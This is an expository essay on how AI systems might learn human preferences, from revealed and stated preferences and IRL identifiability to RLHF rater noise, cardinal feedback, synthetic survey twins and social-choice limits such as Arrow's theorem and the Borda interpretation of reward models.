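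The 0.61 is a median, so it may not fit Ben. Individual answers were also noisy. When the students valued the same gamble again in a later session, the average correlation between their two answers was only 0.55. The researchers also had to estimate the weighting curve and the utility of money from the same answers. To separate the two, they had to assume a particular mathematical shape for each, and they acknowledge that such a fit tests the assumed shapes along with the theory.

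Dropping the weighting curve doesn't work either, because some common patterns of choice fit no utility function. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment, published by Prelec in 1990, in which most people preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Adding a 32% chance of $20,000 to both options makes the first a 34% chance of $20,000 and the second a 1% chance of $30,000 with a 32% chance of $20,000. Most people then preferred the second. The addition raises the expected utility of both options by the same amount, 0.32·u($20,000), so no values of u can produce both preferences. These preferences violate the fourth of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

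An interviewer can reduce the problem by using the same probability in every question, so that its weight cancels out of the equations. This works only if people give that probability the same weight whatever the prizes are, and some psychologists doubt that they do.

### When choices and experience disagree

Even if we could correct for probability weighting, we would recover only decision utility, and people sometimes choose the experience that feels worse. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. When the researchers let them choose which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose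 the longer one (69%, according to the online summary *Duration Neglect*).

The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus another 30 seconds of it, and participants had experienced both before choosing. They most likely relied on memory, which gave a lot of weight to how each trial ended and very little to how long it lasted. The colonoscopy patients had shown the same pattern when rating their procedures afterwards, and here it also affected what people chose to repeat. A system that inferred preferences directly from these choices would wrongly conclude that people like an extra 30 seconds in cold water.

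Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, give a reason for caution before concluding from this that experience is the real measure of value and choice a faulty way to measure it. They described pairs of options to survey respondents and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. One scenario offered two almost identical jobs. One paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 but required work at unusual hours.

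The two rankings usually agreed, and their disagreements were systematic. People's choices were partly explained by things other than predicted well-being, including a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Nobody took either job, so the study compares two kinds of prediction and can't show how the jobs would have felt. It does suggest that some people would knowingly give up some happiness for something else they want. Someone who takes the $140,000 job to pay for her brother's treatment isn't misremembering anything, and an assistant that "corrected" her choice to match her predicted happiness would remove one of her values from the data.

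In both studies, people's choices differ from what would be best for their well-being. Most people would call the first case a mistake and the second a considered choice. They tell the two apart by thinking about memory and family, since the choices alone don't show which one was a mistake.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

The methods so far require someone to sit down and answer questions. Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, tries to infer values from ordinary behaviour. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL runs in the other direction:

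1. Describe the situations a person can be in, the actions available and where each action leads.
2. Record what the person does.
3. Assume how well she pursues her goals.
4. Search for a reward function that would lead someone like that to act as she did.

A designer could also train a system to imitate the person directly, but what it learns may not transfer to new situations. A system trained to imitate a driver in Leeds would learn which turns to take there, which is little use in Lyon. If it instead learned that she wants short journeys and dislikes motorways, it could plan routes in either city, and could find better routes than she does.

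Early versions assumed in step 3 that people act perfectly. Most later ones assume that they usually choose better actions but sometimes slip, with

P(action a) = exp(u(a)) / (sum of exp(u(b)) over every available action b).

With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model. It handles random mistakes well, but not a mistake that someone makes every time. If a woman drives past a quicker road every morning because she has never noticed it, after two hundred mornings she will appear to strongly prefer the slower one.

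IRL is ambiguous even when the person makes no mistakes. A reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good, so it fits any behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports less trivial cases. Its method first trains a system to score how well a course of action serves each of several named values, then uses IRL to infer how much weight an individual gives to each value. In one test, simulated drivers crossed a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network. The drivers gave varying weights to sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time).

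| Value | Weight the driver used | Weight the system inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 0.148 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.405 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.447 |

The system reproduced this driver's routes exactly, apart from ties, but it inferred a moderate concern for sustainability when the driver had none. Fast routes on these roads also tend to save fuel, so the two values are hard to tell apart. The inferred weights correctly predicted which of two random routes the driver would prefer 95% of the time. They would presumably be less accurate in a city where the fastest routes burn the most fuel.

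More data could fix this problem if it showed the driver choosing between routes where the faster one uses more fuel. However, the drivers were programs that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had written to choose routes based only on the drivers' values. Real drivers' choices also depend on mistakes and habit, as when they miss a turning or take a longer route home because they are used to it.

### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

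Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what IRL could learn about people who do make mistakes. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R contains what she values. The planner p is everything that leads from those values to actions, including her skill, her false beliefs and her biases. What she does in each situation, her policy π, is the result of applying the planner to the reward:

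π = p(R).

An observer sees π and wants to infer R, but doesn't know p. This is like trying to work out one factor of 12 without knowing the other.

A man who buys a gym membership in January and goes twice shows how serious this problem is. The first three rows of the table apply the paper's own constructions to him. The last row is the explanation most of his friends would give.

| Planner | Reward | How an assistant would help him |
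|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Renew the membership and keep him on the sofa |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the worst option | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Stop him doing everything he now does |
| A fixed list of what he does, which ignores the reward | 0 for everything | It makes no difference |
| Puts off anything that takes effort | Fitness, with some evenings of rest | Get him to the gym |

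Once someone fills in the details of the last row, all four explanations predict the same purchase and the same evenings, and the list can be extended indefinitely. The first theorem holds because a planner that ignores the reward function is compatible with every possible reward function, so behaviour alone rules out none of them.

An assistant's regret is the gap between its score and the best score it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, show that whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with everything it has seen gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

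Watching for longer does not help, because the theorem already grants the observer complete knowledge of the man's policy. It knows what he would do in every situation, including those he will never face, and the four explanations agree in all of them. In Bayesian terms, new evidence multiplies the odds between two explanations by

P(evidence | first explanation) / P(evidence | second explanation),

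which here always equals 1. The odds stay wherever they started.

Scientists often tolerate this kind of ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the theorem, describes a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as Einstein's equations predict. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, but an engineer computing satellite orbits can use either because both give the same answer. Ambiguity about preferences matters a great deal, however, because an AI system uses its explanation of people's choices to decide what to bring about.

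### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Physicists dismiss the angels because Einstein's theory is simpler. Perhaps an observer of human behaviour could also choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra program. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
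2. Each of the first three explanations in the table is the behaviour plus a short extra program, such as "give 1 point for whatever he does". They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length. So simplicity cannot distinguish the right reward function from its exact opposite.
4. The explanation we would accept is longer, because it has to record exactly how biased the man is and in which situations.

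The fourth step is a conjecture. The paper supports it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. An adequate planner would have to include this effect and its size for each product, which seems to have been larger for chocolate than for wine. Nobody has found a short formula that yields such details.

In 2018, one reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that no human performed any task in the submitted version. Another thought the first theorem added little to the result by Everitt and colleagues and wanted more support for the claim that the sensible explanation is complex, although the authors' reply largely satisfied this reviewer. The programming language can also be chosen somewhat freely, and an odd enough language could make any explanation short.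 However, Step 3 doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is a serious problem for recovering utility from choices even without it.

The problem remains even under the very mild assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want. That assumption rules out the man who always does the worst thing possible, whom nobody believes in anyway. But it does not distinguish the rational man who loves his sofa from the man who puts off exercise, and both are plausible.

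A comment under the *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* essay gives a harder pair of cases. Someone drinks coffee every morning but would rather not need it, and we would like the system to treat the habit as a limitation. The same person has never taken heroin, but if she tried it, she would enjoy it and behave as though she wanted more. A system could treat her abstinence as the mistake and predict her behaviour just as well. The same reasoning would support recommending olives to someone who has never tasted them.

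### Adding the missing assumption

People often infer one another's preferences correctly, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A designer could build in some of these assumptions, for example by treating a choice as a probable mistake if the person regrets it after calming down. Armstrong has since tried to construct a person's whole utility function on this basis.

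The designer still has to decide whose assumptions to use. The 2017 paper cites a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. It also cites a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem much like Prelec's gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. If people disagree about whether breaking the fourth condition is an error, a system can't learn the answer from them as it would learn a fact.

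#### Models of particular biases

A more modest approach is to describe one bias precisely and infer its strength together with the person's preferences. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for short-sighted planning and for discounting the future too steeply.

Suppose an evening at the gym takes the gym member 6 units of effort and brings him 10 units of benefit the next day. He discounts by the formula from the experiment on money and lives, value = amount / (1 + K·delay), with K = 1 and the delay in days. On the evening itself, the effort counts in full and the benefit shrinks to 10/2 = 5, so he stays at home. Thirty days earlier, the effort counts as 6/31 = 0.19 and the benefit as 10/32 = 0.31, so he wants to go and buys the membership. One set of preferences with one bias explains both why he buys the membership and why he later stays at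 home.

This explanation is good, and much more useful than a fixed list of what he does. It still rests on a normative assumption, because the designer decided in advance that steep discounting is a bias and that the true values are the undiscounted 6 and 10. Another designer could count the discounting as part of what the man wants and attribute the membership to a passing enthusiasm. People also have many biases, and if the model leaves out an important one, the system will attribute its effects to preferences, possibly with high confidence.

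#### Evidence about how people reason

The theorem concerns behaviour, so an observer who could also see how someone reaches a decision would have more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds a pair of tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and whoever has the better cards wins the money.

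Alice may call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may call because she is attracted to Bob, wants him to win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites in this hand. But if we could read her decision procedure as a program, we could tell which goal she has. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

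We can read the programs because their variables have descriptive names. Nothing in a brain is labeled "chance of winning", and the brain-scanning studies show how hard it is to tell whether activity in a particular region represents value rather than attention or effort. In practice we would watch Alice play other games, and even then we would rely on what we already believe about people, for instance that someone who wants to lose to Bob won't usually fold when Bob is about to win the hand.

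In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to infer people's reasoning from their choices. Their data come from two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, in which people repeatedly decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. The model first transforms each fact about a patient, for instance by treating any number of dependants above zero as the same. It then adds up the results and compares the patients, using the Bradley–Terry formula in one version. The researchers fit the transformations separately for each participant.

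One participant cared mostly about how many dependants a patient had and how much the patient drank. The difference between no dependants and one mattered far more than the difference between one and two. The number of years a transplant would add to the patient's life counted only if the patient had no dependants, and past crimes hardly counted. A standard logistic model, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight, captured that dependants and drinking mattered most and that crime hardly mattered, but it missed the other patterns.

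The two-stage model predicted this person's choices with 78% accuracy and the logistic model with 76%. Averaged over all participants, both models were 90% accurate in the first study, and in the second the two-stage model was 90% accurate and the logistic model 89%. So the new model predicts choices almost no better than the logistic one. It does offer a different account of how people decide, but nobody knows the participants' real rules well enough to check that account directly. Cousins and colleagues therefore also tested the model on simulated decision-makers whose rules they had written. It recovered both thresholds used by one of these, which gave a patient an extra point for having any dependants and another for having waited more than six years.

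We can know the rule a person used without knowing whether they value what it rewards. The kidney participant may believe that a parent of three has no stronger claim than a parent of one. Or they may have found it tiring to weigh the numbers and settled on a shortcut, in which case an AI system that never gets tired should drop it. The choices are the same in both cases. But because the model expresses the rule in understandable terms, someone could show the participant the rule and ask whether they stand by it, and their answer would be a stated preference.

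## What do stated preferences tell a learner?

Stated preferences can cover things that nobody buys or sells, such as a clean coastline, and situations that have not arisen yet. A woman of sixty can say how she would want to be looked after if she developed dementia, by which time she may no longer be able to make choices that show it. People can also state values that they fail to act on, as the gym member might if someone asked him about fitness.

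The drawback is that these answers are hard to check, because there is often no choice to compare them with.

### Putting a price on what nobody sells

Economists have worked on this problem for decades through contingent valuation, a survey method in which people say what they would pay for a public good. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska, Richard Carson and colleagues interviewed about a thousand American households. They described a programme of escort ships that would prevent another spill like it for ten years, and asked whether people would vote for it if it meant paying a one-off tax of a given amount. The median household would pay about $31, or $2.8 billion nationwide. Most of those households would never visit that coast, so researchers could not have inferred the figure from their travel and shopping.

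One known fault is hypothetical bias, in which people say they would pay more than they really do. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen et al., 2005) collected 28 studies that used the same method to get both a hypothetical sum and a real payment. The median ratio of the stated sum to the real one was 1.35, but some ratios were so large that the mean was 2.60. Because the ratio varies so much, a system can't correct for the bias by dividing every stated sum by the same number, and nobody knows the right number for the Alaskan coast.

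Answers can also be insensitive to scope: people say they would pay about the same for a little of something as for a lot of it. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to put nets over ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were drowning. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A system that learned the value of a bird from the first group would get 4 cents per household, about 90 times what it would get from the third. Kahneman suggested that people picture a single bird covered in oil and name a sum that matches how bad the picture makes them feel.

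Practitioners of contingent valuation reply that much of this comes from poor surveys. Desvousges and colleagues had also told people that the birds at stake made up "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. Anyone who went by those shares had some reason to treat the three cases alike. In 1993 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow chaired a panel that reviewed the method for the US government. The panel recommended interviewing people in person, asking them to vote on whether to pay a specific amount, reminding them what else they could do with the money and testing whether they would pay more for a larger benefit. It concluded that surveys run this way could give courts a reliable enough starting point for assessing damages.

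The practitioners also have some evidence from behaviour. Carson, Flores and colleagues (1996) found 83 studies that valued a good both by survey and by what people did, for instance by how much they spent on travelling to a lake. Over 616 comparisons, the survey figure averaged 0.89 times the behavioural one, so the surveys did not exaggerate overall. This is good evidence that the answers are not meaningless, but it covers only goods whose value can be estimated from behaviour, and the case for asking is strongest for goods whose value can't be. A designer could reasonably use a careful survey to learn that people care about a distant coast, and very roughly how much. The bird surveys are a reason not to scale that figure for a larger or smaller spill.

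### Answers that depend on the question

The form of a question can reverse how a person ranks two options. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets with almost equal average winnings. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose a bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. Of the students, 127 (73%) gave the riskier bet a higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

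The usual explanation is that naming a price makes people think about dollars, so they start from the $16 and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so it isn't limited to hypothetical questions. A system would give the students the safer bet if it learned from their choices, and the riskier one if it learned from their prices. AI developers face a version of this problem when they decide whether raters should pick between two answers or score each one. Lambert points out that the way a screen displays the options also influences which one people prefer.

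Many people may have no ranking in mind until someone asks for one. George Bishop and colleagues reported in 1980 that about a third of the people they surveyed gave an opinion on repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same thing happens when people label data for AI training. They distinguish two kinds of unstable answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion and wants to finish the task, such as a rater who scores a chatbot's routine greeting very differently each time. People form a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. If a rater picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, she may have a real but weak preference, and a developer can defend training on it.

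When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The shift in the average is more worrying, because removing any sizeable group of raters would flip some close votes. The inconsistent raters' errors leaned in one direction; random errors would mostly have cancelled out. A reward model would learn that lean as though it were a value.

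Developers can test whether a rater's answers are stable by repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the options. These checks won't catch a rater who consistently answers a different question than the one developers meant. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Some researchers think that raters mostly apply norms about how an assistant should behave. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but doubt that they do on questions about harm, politics and emotional support.

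### Why a pick does not show strength

When a rater picks A over B, the choice does not show how much better A is, even if the rater is perfectly consistent. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that must choose between an action that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic and one that reliably gives a mediocre result. Everyone ranks the good result first and the catastrophe last, but the right choice depends on how far apart the three results are in value, which the ranking does not show.

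*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows that this also matters when a developer chooses between language models. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, while model B improves the spelling and style of two others. Raters prefer B's answer on two prompts out of three, so a count of wins favours B. But if the correction is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A is better by 100 to 0.4.

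Their theorem is that no training method that uses only such picks can always find the model a developer likes best. The proof is short:

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts. Model A has the better answer to the first, and model B has the better answer to the second.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt. One thinks the first prompt matters more and prefers model A. The other thinks the second matters more and prefers model B.
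3. Both developers would label every pair of answers identically, however many pairs they labelled.
4. A training method that sees only the labels must produce the same result for both developers, so it fails one of them.

As with the gym member, two sets of values produce the same data, but here the designer can fix the problem by collecting different data.

In the theorem, "ordinal" covers only choices between two answers to the same prompt. If a rater also said whether she would rather have the medical correction or the better spelling, she would still be giving a choice without saying how strong it is, but a learner could then tell the two developers apart. From choices between gambles, a learner could also recover how strong her preferences are, as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest trying this. The theorem also concerns only what a method can guarantee,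 so a method without a guarantee may still choose well most of the time.

In practice, developers use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how strongly raters prefer an answer from the choices they make. Whitfill and Slocum object that it would score a spelling correction as highly as the removal of dangerous medical advice, because raters would be almost unanimous about both. They add that most datasets contain only one choice for each pair of answers, so developers can't calculate what percentage of raters prefer each answer. A reward model can partly overcome this second problem by learning from similar pairs. If raters disagree about most changes in tone but almost never about errors of fact, the model can score factual corrections higher. Kaufmann and colleagues say that standard RLHF relies entirely on this kind of generalisation to learn the strength of preferences. Generalisation can't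 solve the first problem, however much data the developer collects.

### Asking raters for amounts

To get amounts directly, Whitfill and Slocum used the economists' question. Five paid labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, picked the better of two chatbot answers and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. This produced over 25,000 judgements. In one pair, a labeller valued a proper list of common data structures at 6.34 more than an answer that was only a spreadsheet error message. In another, a labeller valued a more formal definition of "nuclear family" at 0.13 more than a chatty one. The labellers said that adding an amount made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer.

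The reward model then has to match the amounts as well as the direction. For a prompt x, a worse answer y, a better answer y′ and a stated amount w, training picks the scores r that minimise the sum over all judgements of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

Because w is in the same unit for every prompt, we can use the scores to decide which improvements to give up in exchange for others. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data of this kind, the model with the highest average score is always the one the developer most prefers. The proof assumes that the stated amounts are accurate and that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person who states them.

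They also tested whether the amounts contain useful information. On judgements they had kept out of training, the squared error in predicting the stated amounts was about 56% lower after training on amounts than after training on picks. That is encouraging, but the comparison favours the new method, which they trained to minimise exactly this error. They also argue that Bradley–Terry must be wrong because the amounts do not follow the bell-shaped logistic curve in its formula. But that curve describes how much a rater wavers over one pair of answers, not how the gaps should vary from one pair to another.

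The more important test is whether the amounts lead to better models. Whitfill and Slocum compared a version of direct preference optimisation that uses amounts with the standard version, a common way of training on picks without a separate reward model.

| Test | Trained on picks | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the model that the labeller prefers overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favours the answer that the labeller preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
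| The same, counting each pair by its stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only where the better answer has better content | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only where the better answer has better style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the best evidence. Whole models are usually too big to compare, so Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts and asked labellers which they preferred overall. Training on picks did quite well, despite the theorem. The two methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases. In those cases, the method with amounts chose a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other 92% of the time, against 33% for picks. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several set-ups and expanded this one because its early results looked promising, which is one reason for caution.

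The other rows come from a small open model, Mistral-7B, and are much less certain. Both versions favoured the preferred answer about half the time. When Whitfill and Slocum changed a setting that limits how far training can move the model, both versions scored 34% at one setting, and at another the version trained on amounts scored 65% against 50%. At all three settings, training on amounts did at least as well as training on picks at favouring the preferred answer, with or without weighting by importance, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. It did worse where the better answer had better style, though the two figures for that comparison are what 6 and 5 answers out of 9 would give, so the sample may have been tiny. In another experiment with simulated raters, training on amounts produced average scores 50% higher, but those raters reported the exact size of every gap, which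 real people can't do.

### Can the stated amounts be trusted?

Whitfill and Slocum used hypothetical payments, and they defend this by citing the meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues as evidence that real and hypothetical payments are not very different. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, which partly supports them. Exaggeration may not matter here anyway, because they divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's own standard deviation, so inflating every amount by 35% doesn't change the result.

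Insensitivity to scope is a bigger problem, because dividing by a constant does not remove it. If labellers respond to the medical error as people responded to the birds, they may value the correction at ten times a spelling improvement when it is worth five hundred times as much. The trained model would then rank the two correctly but still sacrifice too many medical corrections for style. The labellers also valued answers they did not need. A patient about to take the wrong dose would presumably pay more for the correction than an undergraduate who is paid $15 an hour to read it. Some labellers compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of using money.

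Five people is also a very small sample. Each judgement in the training data came from a single labeller, and on a small set that several labellers judged, they agreed only about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum explain in a footnote that their theory concerns the preferences of one developer, so it assumes there is no disagreement. They are not trying to combine the preferences of a population, which would also mean dealing with people who misreport their preferences to get their way. But their data came from five people, none of whom was the developer. Dividing by each person's standard deviation makes their amounts comparable only if improvements matter about equally to all of them.

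Kaufmann and colleagues try to learn how strongly people prefer one option to another without asking them directly. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so the method sorts each rater's picks by speed and trains the reward model to score the options further apart when the pick was faster. It compares each rater's speed only with her own, because some people are quicker than others. In simulations, the method did as well as Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. But those simulations used computer-generated response times, and the test on language models used agreement between raters instead of speed. In real use, a quick pick might also mean that the answers were short or that the rater was rushing.

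### Can a model answer in people's place?

Asking people what they prefer is slow and expensive, and a system that serves millions of people would always have more questions than they have time to answer. A language model could guess the answers instead. In September 2026, Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* compared such guesses with the answers of real Americans on nearly 300 survey questions. The synthetic results differed from the human ones by 12 percentage points on average.

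Pew gave the method a good chance to work. As Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains, each person in the survey had a "digital twin". Researchers built and questioned the twins in four steps:

1. They wrote a profile of the person, covering things like age, income, religion and voting, and added 71 variables from a political survey that the same person had taken in 2025.
2. They had one model, GPT-5.1, play a social scientist and add observations about what the profile implied.
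3. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, answer the new survey as that person, one question at a time, with its earlier answers in view.
4. They weighted the twins' answers in the same way as a normal survey and compared the totals.

They did this for three surveys from the first half of 2026, with 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people. The gap was more than 15 points on around 28% of questions. The average error was larger for Republicans (16 points) than for Democrats (14), and larger for Black adults (15) than for white adults (12.5).

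The twins often got the direction of opinion right and missed its strength, as their answers on abortion show:

| Abortion should be | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

A system learning from the twins would have identified the majority view correctly, because 60% of people and 62% of twins were on the legal side. But it would have concluded that nobody wants a complete ban, when one American in nine does. Nearly half of the questions Pew Research Center asked had at least one option that no twin chose. The twins also exaggerated how alike the members of a group are. They put the share of Hispanic adults likely to follow the World Cup at 97%, when it was 43%. People chose "not sure" about four times as often as the twins did, so the system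 would also miss many cases where people have no settled view.

A twelve-point error may not be the best that AI can do. Pew ran Opus at a low reasoning setting, and its researchers acknowledge that asking a model directly for the overall percentages tends to be more accurate. They used twins to see where the errors were. *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (Pew Research Center, 2026) acknowledges that newer models may also do better. On the one survey that both models took, the average error was 11.4 points for Opus and 13.3 for GPT-5.1, but they were wrong on different questions. In the human survey, 69% were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Opus's estimate was 70% and GPT-5.1's was 100%. When asked whether most big issues have clear solutions, 56% of people said yes, while Opus's estimate was 25% and GPT-5.1's was 57%. A developer who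 hadn't surveyed any people would not have known which model was more accurate on each question.

An assistant for one person needs more than accurate group percentages, because digital twins can be wrong about individuals and still produce an accurate total if their errors cancel out. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a separate study which found that digital twins do not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they represent.

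People also change their minds, and the twins' answers lagged behind. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins' estimate was 46% both times. Real approval was last that high in Pew's polls in early 2025. Most of the fall since then had been among Republicans, and in April the twins overestimated Republican approval by 19 points.

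## What happens when many people's preferences are combined?

Even if everyone answered accurately, a developer would still have conflicting preferences. To act on them, a system needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or choice. Economists and mathematicians have studied such rules for elections since the eighteenth century, in a field called social choice theory. Two of its theorems limit what any rule can do with rankings.

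### Arrow's theorem

Anna, her brother and their mother ask an assistant to book one holiday for all three of them. They rank the options as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Seaside | Mountains | Home |
| Her brother | Mountains | Home | Seaside |
| Their mother | Home | Seaside | Mountains |

Two of the three prefer the seaside to the mountains, two prefer the mountains to staying at home, and two prefer staying at home to the seaside. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. Whichever option the assistant chooses, two of them would have preferred the same alternative.

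Kenneth Arrow, who later co-chaired the panel on contingent valuation, proved in 1951 that a different voting system would not solve the problem. He looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

1. It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a group ranking that does not run in a circle.
2. If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
3. The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on what they think of z.
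4. Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

With three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all four.

The family's holiday example proves this for any rule that treats all people alike and all options alike. By condition 3, such a rule must handle every 2–1 split the same way. If it follows the majority, the rankings above produce a circle, and if it follows the minority, they produce the same circle backwards. The only other possibility is to call every 2–1 split a tie. But suppose Anna keeps her ranking, her brother now prefers mountains, then seaside, then home, and their mother prefers seaside, then home, then mountains. The seaside ties with the mountains and the mountains tie with home, so the seaside has to tie with home. Yet all three prefer the seaside to home, so the rule breaks condition 2. Arrow's full proof also covers rules that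 favour some people or some options.

The theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings and must work for every possible combination of them. Majority voting does not produce cycles if people's preferences line up along one scale, as they might when colleagues vote on the office temperature. If a rule had measurements of how much each option was worth to each person, in units comparable between people, it could add the amounts.

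Designers who have only rankings often give up condition 3. The Borda count, for example, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. On the family's original rankings, every option gets 3 points.

### One profitable misreport

Suppose three raters rank four chatbot answers, and a Borda count gives each answer 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a last. Two raters rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the third prefers B, A, C, D. If everyone is honest, A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the third rater instead moves her second choice to last place and reports B, C, D, A, then A drops to 6 points and her favorite, B, wins with 7.

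The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that many other rules share this fault with the Borda count. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, accepts every possible ranking and allows at least three options to win. Unless such a rule makes someone a dictator, a person can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences.

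The theorem does not show that these situations are common or easy to spot. The third rater had to know roughly how the others would vote, and a paid rater who will never use the chatbot has little reason to find out. Members of a campaign group who want the chatbot to take their side have more reason to mark every opposing answer as terrible.

### RLHF as a Borda count

RLHF looks like a way of estimating how good answers are, but it is also an aggregation rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a single reward model fitted to a mixed group of raters ranks answers by their Borda count, even though nobody has asked for a full ranking. They define the Borda count of an answer x as its average chance of being preferred to other answers:

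BC(x) = average over all y of P(x preferred to y).

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey published in June 2026, trace it to a paper on tournaments that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929. Their proof has three steps:

1. Training moves each answer's score until the win rate that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for it, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate.
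2. The predicted average win rate rises with the score.
3. So an answer with a higher actual win rate gets a higher score.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models score all answers with the same set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that a simple model of this kind can score x below y even when every rater prefers x, which cannot happen with a true Borda count.

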